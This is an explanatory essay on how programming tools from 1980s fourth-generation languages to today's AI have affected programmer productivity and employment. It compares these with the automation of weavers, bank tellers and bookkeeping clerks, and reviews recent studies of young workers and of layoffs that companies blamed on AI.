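*A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages* (Corcoran and Macmillan, 1982) gives the example of a hypothetical manager who needs a report for a board meeting the next day. The computer department has a two-year queue. Even if the request goes to the front, someone has to design, write and test a program. The department's analysts complain that small urgent jobs like this one keep them from the large ones.

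According to the Butler Cox Foundation's *The Effective Use of System Building Tools* (1985), a consultancy's report for managers of computer departments, users in most large organisations could still wait several years for a new system. Many also had needs they never mentioned, because they expected the department to be too slow or too expensive. A Jevons effect requires this kind of demand, held back by high costs. The queue is weaker evidence of it, because users will request programs worth less than they cost if the department doesn't charge for its work.

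Hiring more programmers did not look like a solution. Corcoran and Macmillan repeated an estimate that the country would soon need as many programmers as California had people, about 24 million, or some 70 times the number of programmers in the 1980 census. They called this clearly impossible and concluded that non-programmers would have to do the simpler work.

### How the tools worked

RAMIS, FOCUS and NATURAL were among the best-known fourth-generation languages. They descended from report writers such as IBM's RPG, which had spared programmers the work of laying out a printed page.

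Someone first had to describe the data. Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimhan (1983), in *An Analysis of Application Generators*, explain that the system typically displayed a blank form, and an administrator filled in the name and type of each field and how the records were related. After that, any user could refer to the fields by name. In Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, a manual from the maker of FOCUS, a request for salaries by department looks roughly like this:

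```
TABLE FILE EMPLOYEE
SUM SALARY COLUMN-TOTAL
BY DEPARTMENT
END
```

As with the SQL query for average salaries, the user does not specify the steps. According to the manual, the task takes ten steps in COBOL. FOCUS also lays out the printed report, with one line for each department and a total at the bottom.

Application generators did the same for whole programs. Most business programs take one of a few forms, such as a menu, a screen that displays a record, or a nightly update of a file. The generator held a skeleton for each form, and the developer specified the file, the fields and the values to accept. One product, LINC, could also select the skeleton automatically. Developers still wrote ordinary code for anything unusual.

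The time saved therefore depended on how much of an application was standard. If half of a ten-week job was standard and a generator did that half in a tenth of the time, the job would still take 5.5 weeks.

### Martin's argument

Martin argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) that computers were multiplying much faster than programmers, so people would have to put many of them to work without a programmer's help. In *Fourth Generation Programming Languages* (1986), Jacobson summarises the expectation that end users, business consultants and systems analysts would increasingly create the applications. By 1985 Martin was writing that productivity in application development "must increase by two orders of magnitude over the next ten years". That is a hundredfold gain, or 58% a year. At the 3.9% a year that Bessen later measured for American developers, it would take about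 120 years.

Martin also compared programmers to telephone operators, whom callers needed for only 50 to 80 years, until they could dial themselves. Clarke (1991), an Australian information systems specialist, objected that the telephone system had always done essentially one simple thing, while application software does an enormous variety of things and keeps getting more complex.

The argument also depends on the assumption that more computers require proportionately more programming, which is true only if each owner needs custom programs. Clarke notes that ready-made packages had considerable commercial success during the 1980s. If a company sells one accounting program to 10,000 small firms, those firms can use their computers without 10,000 programmers and without their owners having to program.

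### What the productivity tests found

Martin wrote that a language deserved the name "fourth generation" only if its users got "results in one-tenth of the time with COBOL, or less". Clarke, who quotes the remark, complains that marketing departments turned it into a definition. Under that definition, every fourth-generation language saves this much time, because any tool that saves less is excluded.

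*The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (Harel and McLean, 1985) compared COBOL with a newer, nonprocedural language, in which the user doesn't spell out the steps. Clarke cites this paper and two others as evidence against the tenfold claim. He writes that gains of that size appeared only in the construction phase, only for very simple procedures, and only in comparison with a very naive developer. *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages* (Fisher, 1986), a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, reports that Harel and McLean had held in an earlier paper that the newer languages needed less code than COBOL for the same application but used more of the computer's resources. Fisher warned against treating less code as higher productivity, since a short program can be very hard for the next programmer to maintain.

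In *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development* (1988), Misra and Jalics built the same application in COBOL, dBase III and PC/Focus, the version of FOCUS for personal computers. The dBase III and PC/Focus versions needed 29% to 39% fewer lines of code than the COBOL version. But PC/Focus took almost twice as much development time as COBOL, and dBase III saved only a little.

Their paper drew complaints at once. In *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Sheidler (1988), who worked for the maker of FOCUS, wrote that a task for which Misra and Jalics had needed a roundabout solution took 31 lines. In *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Mresse (1988), a Zurich academic, questioned the experimental setup. Misra and Jalics answered that they had never called fourth-generation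 languages unnecessary, but would not accept a tool as fourth-generation just because it was labeled that way.

The Butler Cox Foundation found much larger gains in the field. It gathered information on more than 70 installations in five countries and calculated productivity for about 30 of them. It measured output in function points, which reflect what a system does for its users, because counting lines of code would penalise a language that needs fewer of them. It put normal productivity in COBOL at 0.35 function points per working day, and productivity with advanced tools usually between 1.5 and 7.5.

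| Evidence | Comparison with COBOL | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and Jalics | PC/Focus, one application | 90% slower |
| Misra and Jalics | dBase III, the same application | 15% faster |
| Verner and Tate, late 1980s | one fourth-generation tool | 4 to 5 times less effort |
| Butler Cox Foundation | advanced tools, about 30 installations | 4 to 20 times as fast |
| Martin, as Jacobson reports him | simple commercial applications | typically 10 times, at most 80 |

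The studies at the two extremes have opposite weaknesses. Misra and Jalics compared tools on the same application, but they used only one, and a developer's familiarity with a particular tool could decide the outcome. The consultancy looked at real projects, but seldom at the same system built twice, and organisations presumably used the tools where they expected them to work well. One of its cases is close to a fair comparison. At the Santa Fe Railway, four people using a tool called Mapper took 17 months to build a system that included railway yard operations. A parallel team of up to 20 took two years to build an equivalent yard system. The larger team used at most about seven times as much labour, but it was writing in assembly language, not COBOL.

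### Slow programs and the New Jersey failure

The newer tools usually produced slower programs. Matos and Jalics (1989), in *An experimental analysis of the performance of fourth generation tools on PCs*, compared several tools with COBOL on thirteen database tasks. Across the comparisons of the late 1980s, programs built with the tools ran anywhere from six times faster than COBOL to 174 times slower. One cause was that some generators kept the developer's specifications in tables and interpreted them on every run instead of producing a finished program. As with early compilers, slow code hardly mattered in a program that ran once, but it could overload the computer if a thousand clerks used the program all day.

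Complexity was the other limit. Fisher writes that most of the tools worked well up to a vague level of complexity, beyond which a lower-level language was usually easier. Users can't change the details that a tool hides from them.

The New Jersey motor vehicle department ran into both limits in 1985. On a consulting firm's recommendation, the state had a new registration system written in a fourth-generation language to speed up coding and testing. INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a market research report, says the $6.5 million system was supposed to support 1,000 terminals but foundered at 200. Responses that should have taken three to five seconds took more than five minutes. The system sent renewal notices to the wrong drivers, and the state stopped the police from citing people for driving unregistered cars because its records were unreliable.

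The vendor said it had warned the consultants that about a fifth of the subsystems needed heavy processing and should be written in COBOL. For the overnight batch work, the vendor's language took as many lines as COBOL. INPUT suspected that the database design had caused more of the delay than the language had, so the case is not a clean test of the language. The early saving on coding did the state little good, though, because the consulting firm had to redo the system.

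### Brooks and the limits of tools

In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, published the essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulty of software into an essential part and an accidental (meaning incidental) part. The essential part is working out exactly what the program must do in every case and how its pieces fit together, and the incidental part is expressing that in a language a machine can run. He argued that tools reduce only the incidental part and that earlier tools had already removed most of it, so no single development would bring a tenfold gain in productivity within ten years.

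If a share p of the work is incidental and a tool removes all of it, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). A tenfold gain requires p to be at least 0.9.

INPUT had made nearly the same calculation a year earlier. It put programming and testing at about 15% of a system's lifetime cost and maintenance at about 60%. A tool that does the programming and testing in a fifth of the time therefore saves 12% of the lifetime cost. Without maintenance, programming and testing make up 15 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so a tool that eliminated them would raise productivity only 1.6 times.

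The Butler Cox Foundation's members, who reported gains of four times or more, may have chosen simple systems or overstated their results. But the tools also cut work outside programming. Developers could show users a working prototype and skip much of the written specification, and a team of three spends less time on coordination than a team of twenty. An application generator also comes with a ready-made design, which is part of what Brooks called essential. Brooks accepted that generators had worked well for problems that a few parameters can describe, such as sorting, but doubted that the method would extend to ordinary software. A salary report is a problem of that kind. Once the user has named the file, the columns and the order, no design decisions remain, so nearly all the labour of writing it in COBOL was incidental, and a tenfold saving is believable.

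The next wave of tools, called computer-aided software engineering (CASE), was meant to help with analysis and design, which fourth-generation languages had mostly not addressed. An analyst drew diagrams of a system's data and processes, and the software checked them for consistency. Some products then generated code from the diagrams. One evaluation, by Lauber and Lempp, found that CASE raised the cost of requirements and design, lowered the cost of coding and checking, and saved 9% overall. Another found gains of 40% on one project and 128% on a second. Many companies bought CASE tools but did not use them.

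Brooks would have predicted Lauber and Lempp's result. Drawing a diagram precise enough for a machine to turn into code requires making all the same decisions as writing the code, so much of the work moves to an earlier stage. His forecast holds up well for large systems and for the industry as a whole, but less well for reports and simple record-keeping, which made up much of what users were waiting for.

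### Users, programmers and the prediction

Users began producing many of their own reports. Companies set up "information centres", where specialists taught employees to use the tools and helped them when they got stuck. EDP Analyzer reported in 1981 that more than 800 people used IBM Canada's centre, with help from eleven analysts, and accounted for a quarter of the company's computer use. That is about three working days of an analyst's time per user each year. The centre therefore saved professional labour only if the average user would otherwise have needed more than three days of a programmer's time a year. Many would probably have gone without the reports instead.

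Clarke found that by 1991 end users used the tools much more often than professionals did, especially for one-off questions about data. This relieved professionals of some of that work, but it depended on well-managed, standardised data, which somebody had to maintain. Professionals used the tools mainly for prototypes and small systems, and still wrote the demanding parts in languages like COBOL. *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989), an analysis for a Butler Cox programme, found that COBOL and IBM mainframes still dominated the projects it covered.

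Programming jobs kept growing during the 1980s, and the number of Americans in computer occupations roughly doubled, although Martin's readers had reason to expect otherwise. But if most professionals were still writing COBOL, the growth is weak evidence of how the new tools affected employment at companies that relied on them.

The Butler Cox Foundation modelled an imaginary department that spends 36% of its budget on development, 12% on maintenance and the rest on running its systems. If the department adopts the tools and keeps its staff, then after five years it has built nearly four times as many systems, and its total costs have risen more than 2.5 times, mostly because of spending on computers. If it builds only as many systems as before, its costs end up 24% lower, entirely because it needs fewer people. Staff account for about half of the budget, so this saving requires cutting roughly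 half of them.

To keep everyone employed, then, the organisation has to want four times as many systems when the cost of each falls by a little over a third, a demand elasticity of about 3. That condition is demanding, but not absurd for a department with a queue several years long and further requests that nobody had bothered to submit. The Corporation of Lloyd's, for instance, had long wanted a particular system but had rejected every quotation from its own computer department and from outside suppliers. With FOCUS, the department could offer a price that Lloyd's accepted. The consultancy expected most organisations to end up between the two extremes, with more systems and some savings.

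It also advised departments that adopted the tools to reduce or abolish the division between analysts and programmers. In their 1974 study, Critchlow and colleagues had already seen that division breaking down at some sites.

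## Weavers, bank tellers and bookkeepers under automation

The number of American programmers has grown for about seventy years while new languages and tools made software cheaper to produce. Jobs in American cotton mills grew for a century or more while machines made cloth cheaper, and the number of bank tellers did not fall for about thirty years after cash machines spread. Both occupations then shrank. The number of bookkeeping clerks began to fall soon after the spreadsheet arrived, while the number of accountants, who used the same software, grew.

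### Cotton cloth

In the early 19th century the average American adult had one set of clothes. Cloth was expensive, and farm families slowly made much of it at home. Bessen (2015) writes in *Toil and Technology* that during the 19th century power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of factory weaving jobs still increased.

Paid weaving jobs could increase only if the factories' output grew more than fiftyfold. The US population grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900, so, leaving trade aside, each person must have bought several times as much factory cloth. Some of it replaced cloth that families had woven for themselves, so the number of paid weavers could rise even if fewer people wove.

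*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. In all three, automation at first came with more jobs and later with fewer.

In his column *Automation and jobs*, a summary of the paper, Bessen rules out faster automation as the cause of the later job losses. Output per worker in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the 19th century, when jobs were increasing, and in the late 20th, when they were disappearing. Buyers responded differently to lower prices in the two periods. At first, each fall in price led people with one set of clothes to buy another. By the mid-20th century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and furniture as well. Lower prices still increased cloth sales, but not enough to make up for the labour that the machines saved.

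### How demand becomes inelastic

Bessen's explanation builds on an 1844 idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit. People value some uses of a good more than others. Cloth for a first set of clothes is worth a great deal, for a second set less, and for a chair cover less still. People buy the good for every use that is worth more to them than the price. A price cut therefore adds many new uses when the price is high, but few when it is already low, because few remain.

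The table below applies this to 1,000 possible uses of an invented product. At each step, the labour per item halves and the price falls in proportion. The values of the uses follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are modest and a few are many times larger. Bessen found that this pattern closely fits the textile, steel and car industries.

| Hours of work per item | Items bought | Total hours of work |
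|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 152 |
| 4 | 83 | 332 |
| 2 | 244 | 488 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 756 | 378 |
| 0.25 | 917 | 229 |
| 0.125 | 981 | 123 |

Productivity doubles from each row to the next, and people buy more every time. Employment more than triples and then falls below its starting level. The price elasticity of demand is about 2.1 over the first step, about 1 over the third and 0.1 over the last.

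Someone who had seen only the first three rows would have measured elastic demand and might have predicted many more jobs. The size of each improvement also affects employment. When an item takes two hours, a machine that doubles productivity leaves employment roughly level, but one that raises productivity eightfold at once cuts employment by more than half. On a curve like this one, employment also peaks sooner when productivity grows faster.

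In reality the list of uses grows, because richer customers can afford more of them and inventors add others. Bessen's chart of purchases against productivity does not account for changes in income, but he finds the same decline in elasticity in a fuller statistical analysis.

Foreign competition probably also made the later losses of American textile jobs larger. Crane and Soto, the Federal Reserve Board economists, compare an occupation's growth with that of the industries that employ it, and they attribute most of the fall in sewing machine operators since 1980 to the shrinking of the whole domestic textile industry under foreign competition. Imports do not reduce the amount of cloth that Americans buy, so they can't explain why purchases levelled off.

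Bessen's model doesn't show which industries are still on the rising side of the curve. He cites studies in which information technology increased employment in many industries and reduced it in others, while studies of robots have had conflicting results. He expects many workers to have to change industry or occupation, even if total employment doesn't fall.

### The handloom weavers

Hand weaving was already a large paid trade in Britain when the power loom arrived. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers lost their work within a few decades. A smaller number of power-loom workers replaced them, working for lower wages in dangerous conditions.

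Most of the displaced weavers had no other work to move into. MIT Stone Center (2026), a research centre on work and inequality, finds that for at least the first two decades of the 19th century, cotton factories grew too slowly to employ many of them. No other industry was booming, especially in Lancashire, where many of them lived, and machines had already taken over spinning, the main related trade. Repairing power looms created some jobs, but too few. Factory employment grew quickly only in the 1820s, when other kinds of factory work expanded, and by then a weaver who was 30 in 1800 would have been over 50.

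Bessen writes that factory workers' wages also stagnated for decades, until technical skills and training became standardised, and then rose sharply. Late in the century, American weavers' wages rose much faster than those of other workers, because machines had left them with valuable skills, such as coordinating several looms.

### Bank tellers

Chemical Bank installed an early networked cash machine in New York in 1969. According to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine*, the United States had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Crane and Soto find that teller employment was flat from about 1980, so most of the increase must have come in the 1970s, before cash machines were common.

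Cash machines took over some of the tellers' most common tasks, such as dispensing cash and taking deposits. Bessen reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, less than the 54% needed to keep the number of urban tellers level. On these figures, urban teller jobs fell by roughly 7%, although tellers in those years became a standard example of automation without job losses.

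Handling cash became a less important part of the remaining tellers' work, and banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, particularly small businesses, and sell them loans and other services.

Deregulation, as well as cheaper branches, contributed to the expansion. Many states had long restricted where banks could open branches, and between the 1970s and the 1990s state governments and Congress removed most of these limits. Banks would have opened some of the new branches even without cash machines, just as companies would have hired some programmers even without FORTRAN, because computers were getting cheaper.

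Crane and Soto calculate that if tellers had kept their share of banking employment, their number would have grown greatly. Suppose 30 of a bank's 100 employees are tellers and its staff doubles. With a constant share, it would have 60 tellers. If it still has 30, it employs half as many tellers as a bank of its size once did, and the cash machine is the obvious candidate for the cause.

Cash machines may have eliminated fewer than 30 teller jobs at the bank. If cheaper branches were one reason it grew, it would have had fewer than 200 employees without the machines, and so fewer than 60 tellers. Crane and Soto acknowledge that their method can't detect this effect. The calculation is good evidence that the machines replaced tellers' labour, but weaker evidence of how many teller jobs there would have been without them.

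#### The later fall

Teller employment fell after about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, an article by the investment firm's chief economist, notes that the cash machine automated one task, while mobile banking largely replaced the trip to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used branches for their banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. A law passed in 2000 had helped this shift by giving electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones.

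The United States had 339,200 bank tellers in 2025, more than 40% fewer than in 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The Bureau projects that the number will fall another 13% by 2035. It expects banks to have fewer branches and fewer tellers in each, as machines become able to issue debit cards and spot counterfeit notes, and as one teller serves customers at several branches by video.

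Weaving jobs declined once people had as many clothes as they wanted, whereas teller jobs declined because people found ways to bank without a branch. Cheaper branches could no longer create enough teller jobs to make up for that. The equivalent risk for programmers would be customers getting the software they want without employing a programmer, by writing it themselves or having a machine write it.

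Schickling believes that AI is still in its cash machine phase, in which it speeds up some tasks and leaves most jobs intact. He expects more disruption if companies reorganise their work around it, but considers fears of widespread job loss "likely overblown". He points out that mobile banking created new occupations, such as cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers. Few tellers could have moved straight into these, since tellers typically start with a high school diploma and a short period of training. His reassurance about the early phase is reasonable, but teller employment was stable for thirty years before mobile banking reduced it, so stable employment now does not rule out later losses.

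### Bookkeeping clerks and accountants

VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program for personal computers, was in its first full year on sale in 1980. In a radio report on WUWM (2015), its first registered owner, an accountant named Sneider, recalled being "flabbergasted" by it. The program did in seconds what had taken a person a day. Clients began to ask him what would happen if they hired more employees, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Few had asked when each answer took a day's work. Demand for such calculations was elastic, and accountants got the extra work.

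Clerks who did the sums by hand lost their jobs. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites an estimate from the podcast Planet Money that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, using the Bureau's data, found that the number of bookkeepers and clerks fell from 2.0 million in 1987 to 1.5 million in 2000. Over the same years, accountants and auditors increased from 1.3 to 1.5 million, and financial managers and analysts from 0.6 to 1.5 million. Together, the three groups grew by about 15%.

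The current figures for clerks and for accountants' pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The accountants' job count and projection come from the Bureau's profile *Accountants and Auditors*.

| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Median pay, 2025 | Usual education on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 339,200 (2025) | −13% | $43,030 | high school diploma |
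| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | −6% | $50,670 | some college |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | +5% | $83,680 | bachelor's degree |

The number of clerks in 2025 is close to Morgan Stanley's figure for 2000, so either the decline paused for 25 years or the two sources count different people. Crane and Soto's comparison avoids some of this difficulty. They find that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell far behind the growth of the industries that employed them. Data-entry keyers, the census title that replaced keypunch operators, grew quickly at first but lost ground from the 1990s, possibly because of the internet and offshoring.

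As with the keypunch operators, the decline need not mean many dismissals. The Bureau expects the number of clerks to fall by 85,600 between 2025 and 2035, but it also expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Employers could reduce the number of clerks by that much by leaving about one vacancy in seventeen unfilled. Most of the people affected would then be those who would otherwise have entered the occupation.

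Accountants may not keep growing in number either. The technology analyst Evans notes in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of automation, from calculating machines to cloud software. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier. Employers complained that they could not find enough accountants, and fewer people were taking the professional exam than in any year since 2006. This looks like a shortage of applicants rather than of work, although the number of employed accountants would fall in either case.

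### The same questions for software

#### Is demand still elastic?

Bessen's software figures imply an elasticity of about 2, but that figure describes past price cuts and probably overstates the response to them. In the invented example above, an elasticity of 2 falls to about 1 after the price halves twice more. Software may be further from that point than cloth was, because each new device, from the personal computer to the smartphone, has added uses for it. But cloth also gained new uses, and purchases of it still levelled off.

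If demand is still elastic, output growth should rise by more than productivity growth does. By Bessen's figures, output per developer has grown about 2.1 percentage points a year faster since 2022, so growth in software output should have sped up by at least that much, other things being equal. A smaller increase would suggest that demand is becoming saturated. However, three years is too short for a firm answer, and higher interest rates or a weak economy could hide the response of demand.

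#### Who does the new work?

New work can also go to a different occupation. Bessen gives the example of desktop publishing, which reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers. Automatic machine tools, which cut metal under the control of a program, created the new occupation of machine tool programmer. Crane and Soto find that the number of these programmers grew dramatically after 1980, although employment in their industries would have implied a flat or falling number.

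Even people who keep the same job title may not share the gains. When design moved from print to the web and then to phones, the best-paid tenth of graphic designers taught themselves the new skills and earned six-figure salaries. The median designer still worked mainly in print, and Bessen found that the median wage had stagnated for 30 years.

Programming has already followed the bookkeeping pattern once, with better-paid software developers replacing computer programmers. Accountants, too, are better paid, earning about 65% more than bookkeeping clerks. The Bureau says some clerks become accountants after further education and experience, but its counts don't show how many.

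## Programmers' employment since ChatGPT

The number of Americans who write code for a living has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but much more slowly than before. Also in 2022, interest rates rose, a tax change made software development more expensive, and technology companies ended their rapid pandemic hiring. Any of these could have slowed the growth of programming jobs even without AI.

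### Who counts as a coder

The Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto tried to separate these causes. They studied programming because people use AI heavily for it. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of the workforce, but more than a third of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were for tasks in those occupations.

A Labor Department database rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto counted workers as "coders" if their occupation scored above 2.76. Ten occupations qualified, with about 5.7 million workers in total. Most of these workers are software developers, computer scientists or web developers, but the group also includes physicists and the people who program computer-controlled machine tools.

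Software developers almost failed to qualify. The database gives them no programming score, and an estimate based on their official list of tasks came to only 2.28, because the list is mostly about designing software and meeting clients. Crane and Soto set the score at 4 by hand because many developers had described their duties as "write code" or something similar in a 2018 census survey. These answers are further evidence that designers have taken over much of the coding.

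### Comparing coders with their industries

Employment growth in an occupation can slow because its employers are struggling or because they want fewer such workers. Crane and Soto separated the two causes with the method they had applied to bank tellers. They used about eleven years of monthly data from a household survey to calculate how many coders each industry would employ if their number had grown as fast as the rest of its workforce, then added up the results.

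| Industries | Coder growth per year before November 2022 | Growth per year since | Slowdown | Slowdown that industry growth doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| More than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |

In the last row, the unexplained slowdown is larger than the total slowdown because the number of other staff in those industries grew faster after 2022 and the number of coders did not keep up.

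A shortfall of 3% a year for three years, starting from about 5.8 million coders, comes to roughly 500,000 jobs, but Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy. Many would-be coders presumably found other work, and some may now use their coding skills as managers or analysts. Cheaper software may also have raised employment elsewhere, which their method can't detect.

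As a check, they repeated the calculation for the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI, where ChatGPT should have made little difference. Growth in those jobs did not slow in the main version of the test. When they left out 2022 and 2023, it slowed by about one point, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

The result is less certain under other definitions of a coder. When the group was made about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

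Other figures in the paper suggest that trouble in the industries themselves played a larger part than the table implies. In the government's survey of employers, which is far bigger than the household survey, total employment in coder-heavy industries grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year during it. After ChatGPT's release it fell by 1% a year. This slowdown of about five points is close to the six points for coders within those industries. The two surveys group industries differently, so the comparison is rough, but three points a year may be too much to attribute to a shock specific to coders.

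### What else changed in 2022

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made borrowing harder for companies that had expanded quickly. Customers shifted their spending back offline, advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta, and investors lost faith in cryptocurrency firms. Employment at software publishers, which had grown by 10.4% a year during the pandemic, stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that by mid-2025 employment in the coder-heavy industries was about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. On that evidence, much of the later stagnation was a correction after overhiring.

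These shocks affected whole industries, so the comparison with other staff should mostly remove them. The tax change is harder to rule out because it may have applied to developers more than to their colleagues. Until 2022 a company could deduct the cost of research and development, which usually includes developers' salaries, in the year it spent the money. After that it had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 that it has already spent.

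Studies of the tax change disagree about whether it reduced research spending. Crane and Soto found a similar unexplained slowdown in industries with few coders, where the new rule should have mattered less, and they take this as some evidence that the tax change does not explain the slowdown.

The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. The gap between coders and the rest of their industries widened significantly only in mid-2024, which is plausible if companies needed time to see what the tools could do. But a statistical test for sudden changes put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto think the test picked up the end of the pandemic instead of the arrival of AI, and they may be right because the sample is so small.

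Even if AI is the cause, it may not have made anyone more productive yet. Hiring and firing cost money, so a company that expects to need fewer coders in two years may stop replacing those who leave. Crane and Soto also found no break in coders' average pay, although a shift towards older and better-paid staff could hide one. They leave open whether demand for coding is elastic enough to reverse the trend later.

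### Workers aged 22 to 25

Evidence from across the economy suggests that the change has mostly affected young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

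Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Relative to the other three groups, employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell by 19%. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, leads with this gap, which was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

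Employers hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Young workers in the most exposed jobs left their employers less often than before, as did workers in other jobs. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work through tasks with it. The researchers suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is mainly what new graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

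Young people's employment fell in software development, but also in other occupations. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, so the tax rule on software costs can't explain the whole gap.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Three of their checks support this caution.

#### Education

Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9, or to 6 in a second sample. If AI replaces what people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted gap is the better estimate.

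#### Earlier trends

Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal is unlikely to explain them.

#### Other surveys

The gap between 2022 and 2024 is about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, but 13 points in the payroll records. In professional, information and financial services, both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. So the finding is probably sound for the kind of company that hires many developers, but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

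### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found no general fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI. Crane and Soto cite Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which found little effect of AI on workers' pay or employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite three other studies that reached a similar conclusion about exposed jobs, by Chandar (a member of their team, writing separately), by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab.

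These results are compatible with the gap for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group lowers total employment by only about 1%, which is easy to miss in a survey. Across all ages in the payroll data, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% overall.

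That gap of two points is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve estimate, in which coders alone fell about nine points short over three years. Coders may have done worse than the other exposed occupations, such as customer service. The samples also differ. The payroll study follows the same companies throughout, mostly larger ones, so it leaves out those that closed.

Other researchers accept that young people in jobs exposed to AI have done badly but doubt that AI is the main reason. Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs began to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed to the rise in interest rates. Lambert and Schindler found that the link with AI weakens considerably once they allow for working from home, which can make it harder to train beginners.

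Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested the interest-rate and working-from-home explanations on payroll data, and the gap remained in both cases. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies. The working-from-home result may depend on the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other teams have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain.

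### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

If AI mainly reduces hiring, layoffs will reflect little of its effect, even though they get most of the publicity. Narayanan and Kapoor examined news stories about layoffs of software engineers and found that the evidence for AI as the cause was weak in every case.

Block, the company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI now allowed smaller and flatter teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who had worked on Cash App, and who had turned down a 75% raise and quit, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

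Snap, which runs Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said was writing 65% of the company's new code. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had been demanding cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in the augmented-reality division and covered many kinds of work. If AI had been the reason, one would expect cuts to programmers and similar staff in every division.

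Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, announced 3,000 job cuts in May along with deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reporters connected the two. The chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that he was removing layers of management. His denial is no more reliable than an executive's claim that AI did cause layoffs, but coding tools don't do the management jobs he described.

Surveys suggest that the habit is widespread. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of American hiring managers in one survey admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than a shortage of money. The survey came from a company that sells résumé templates, so it deserves little weight. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI already in use.

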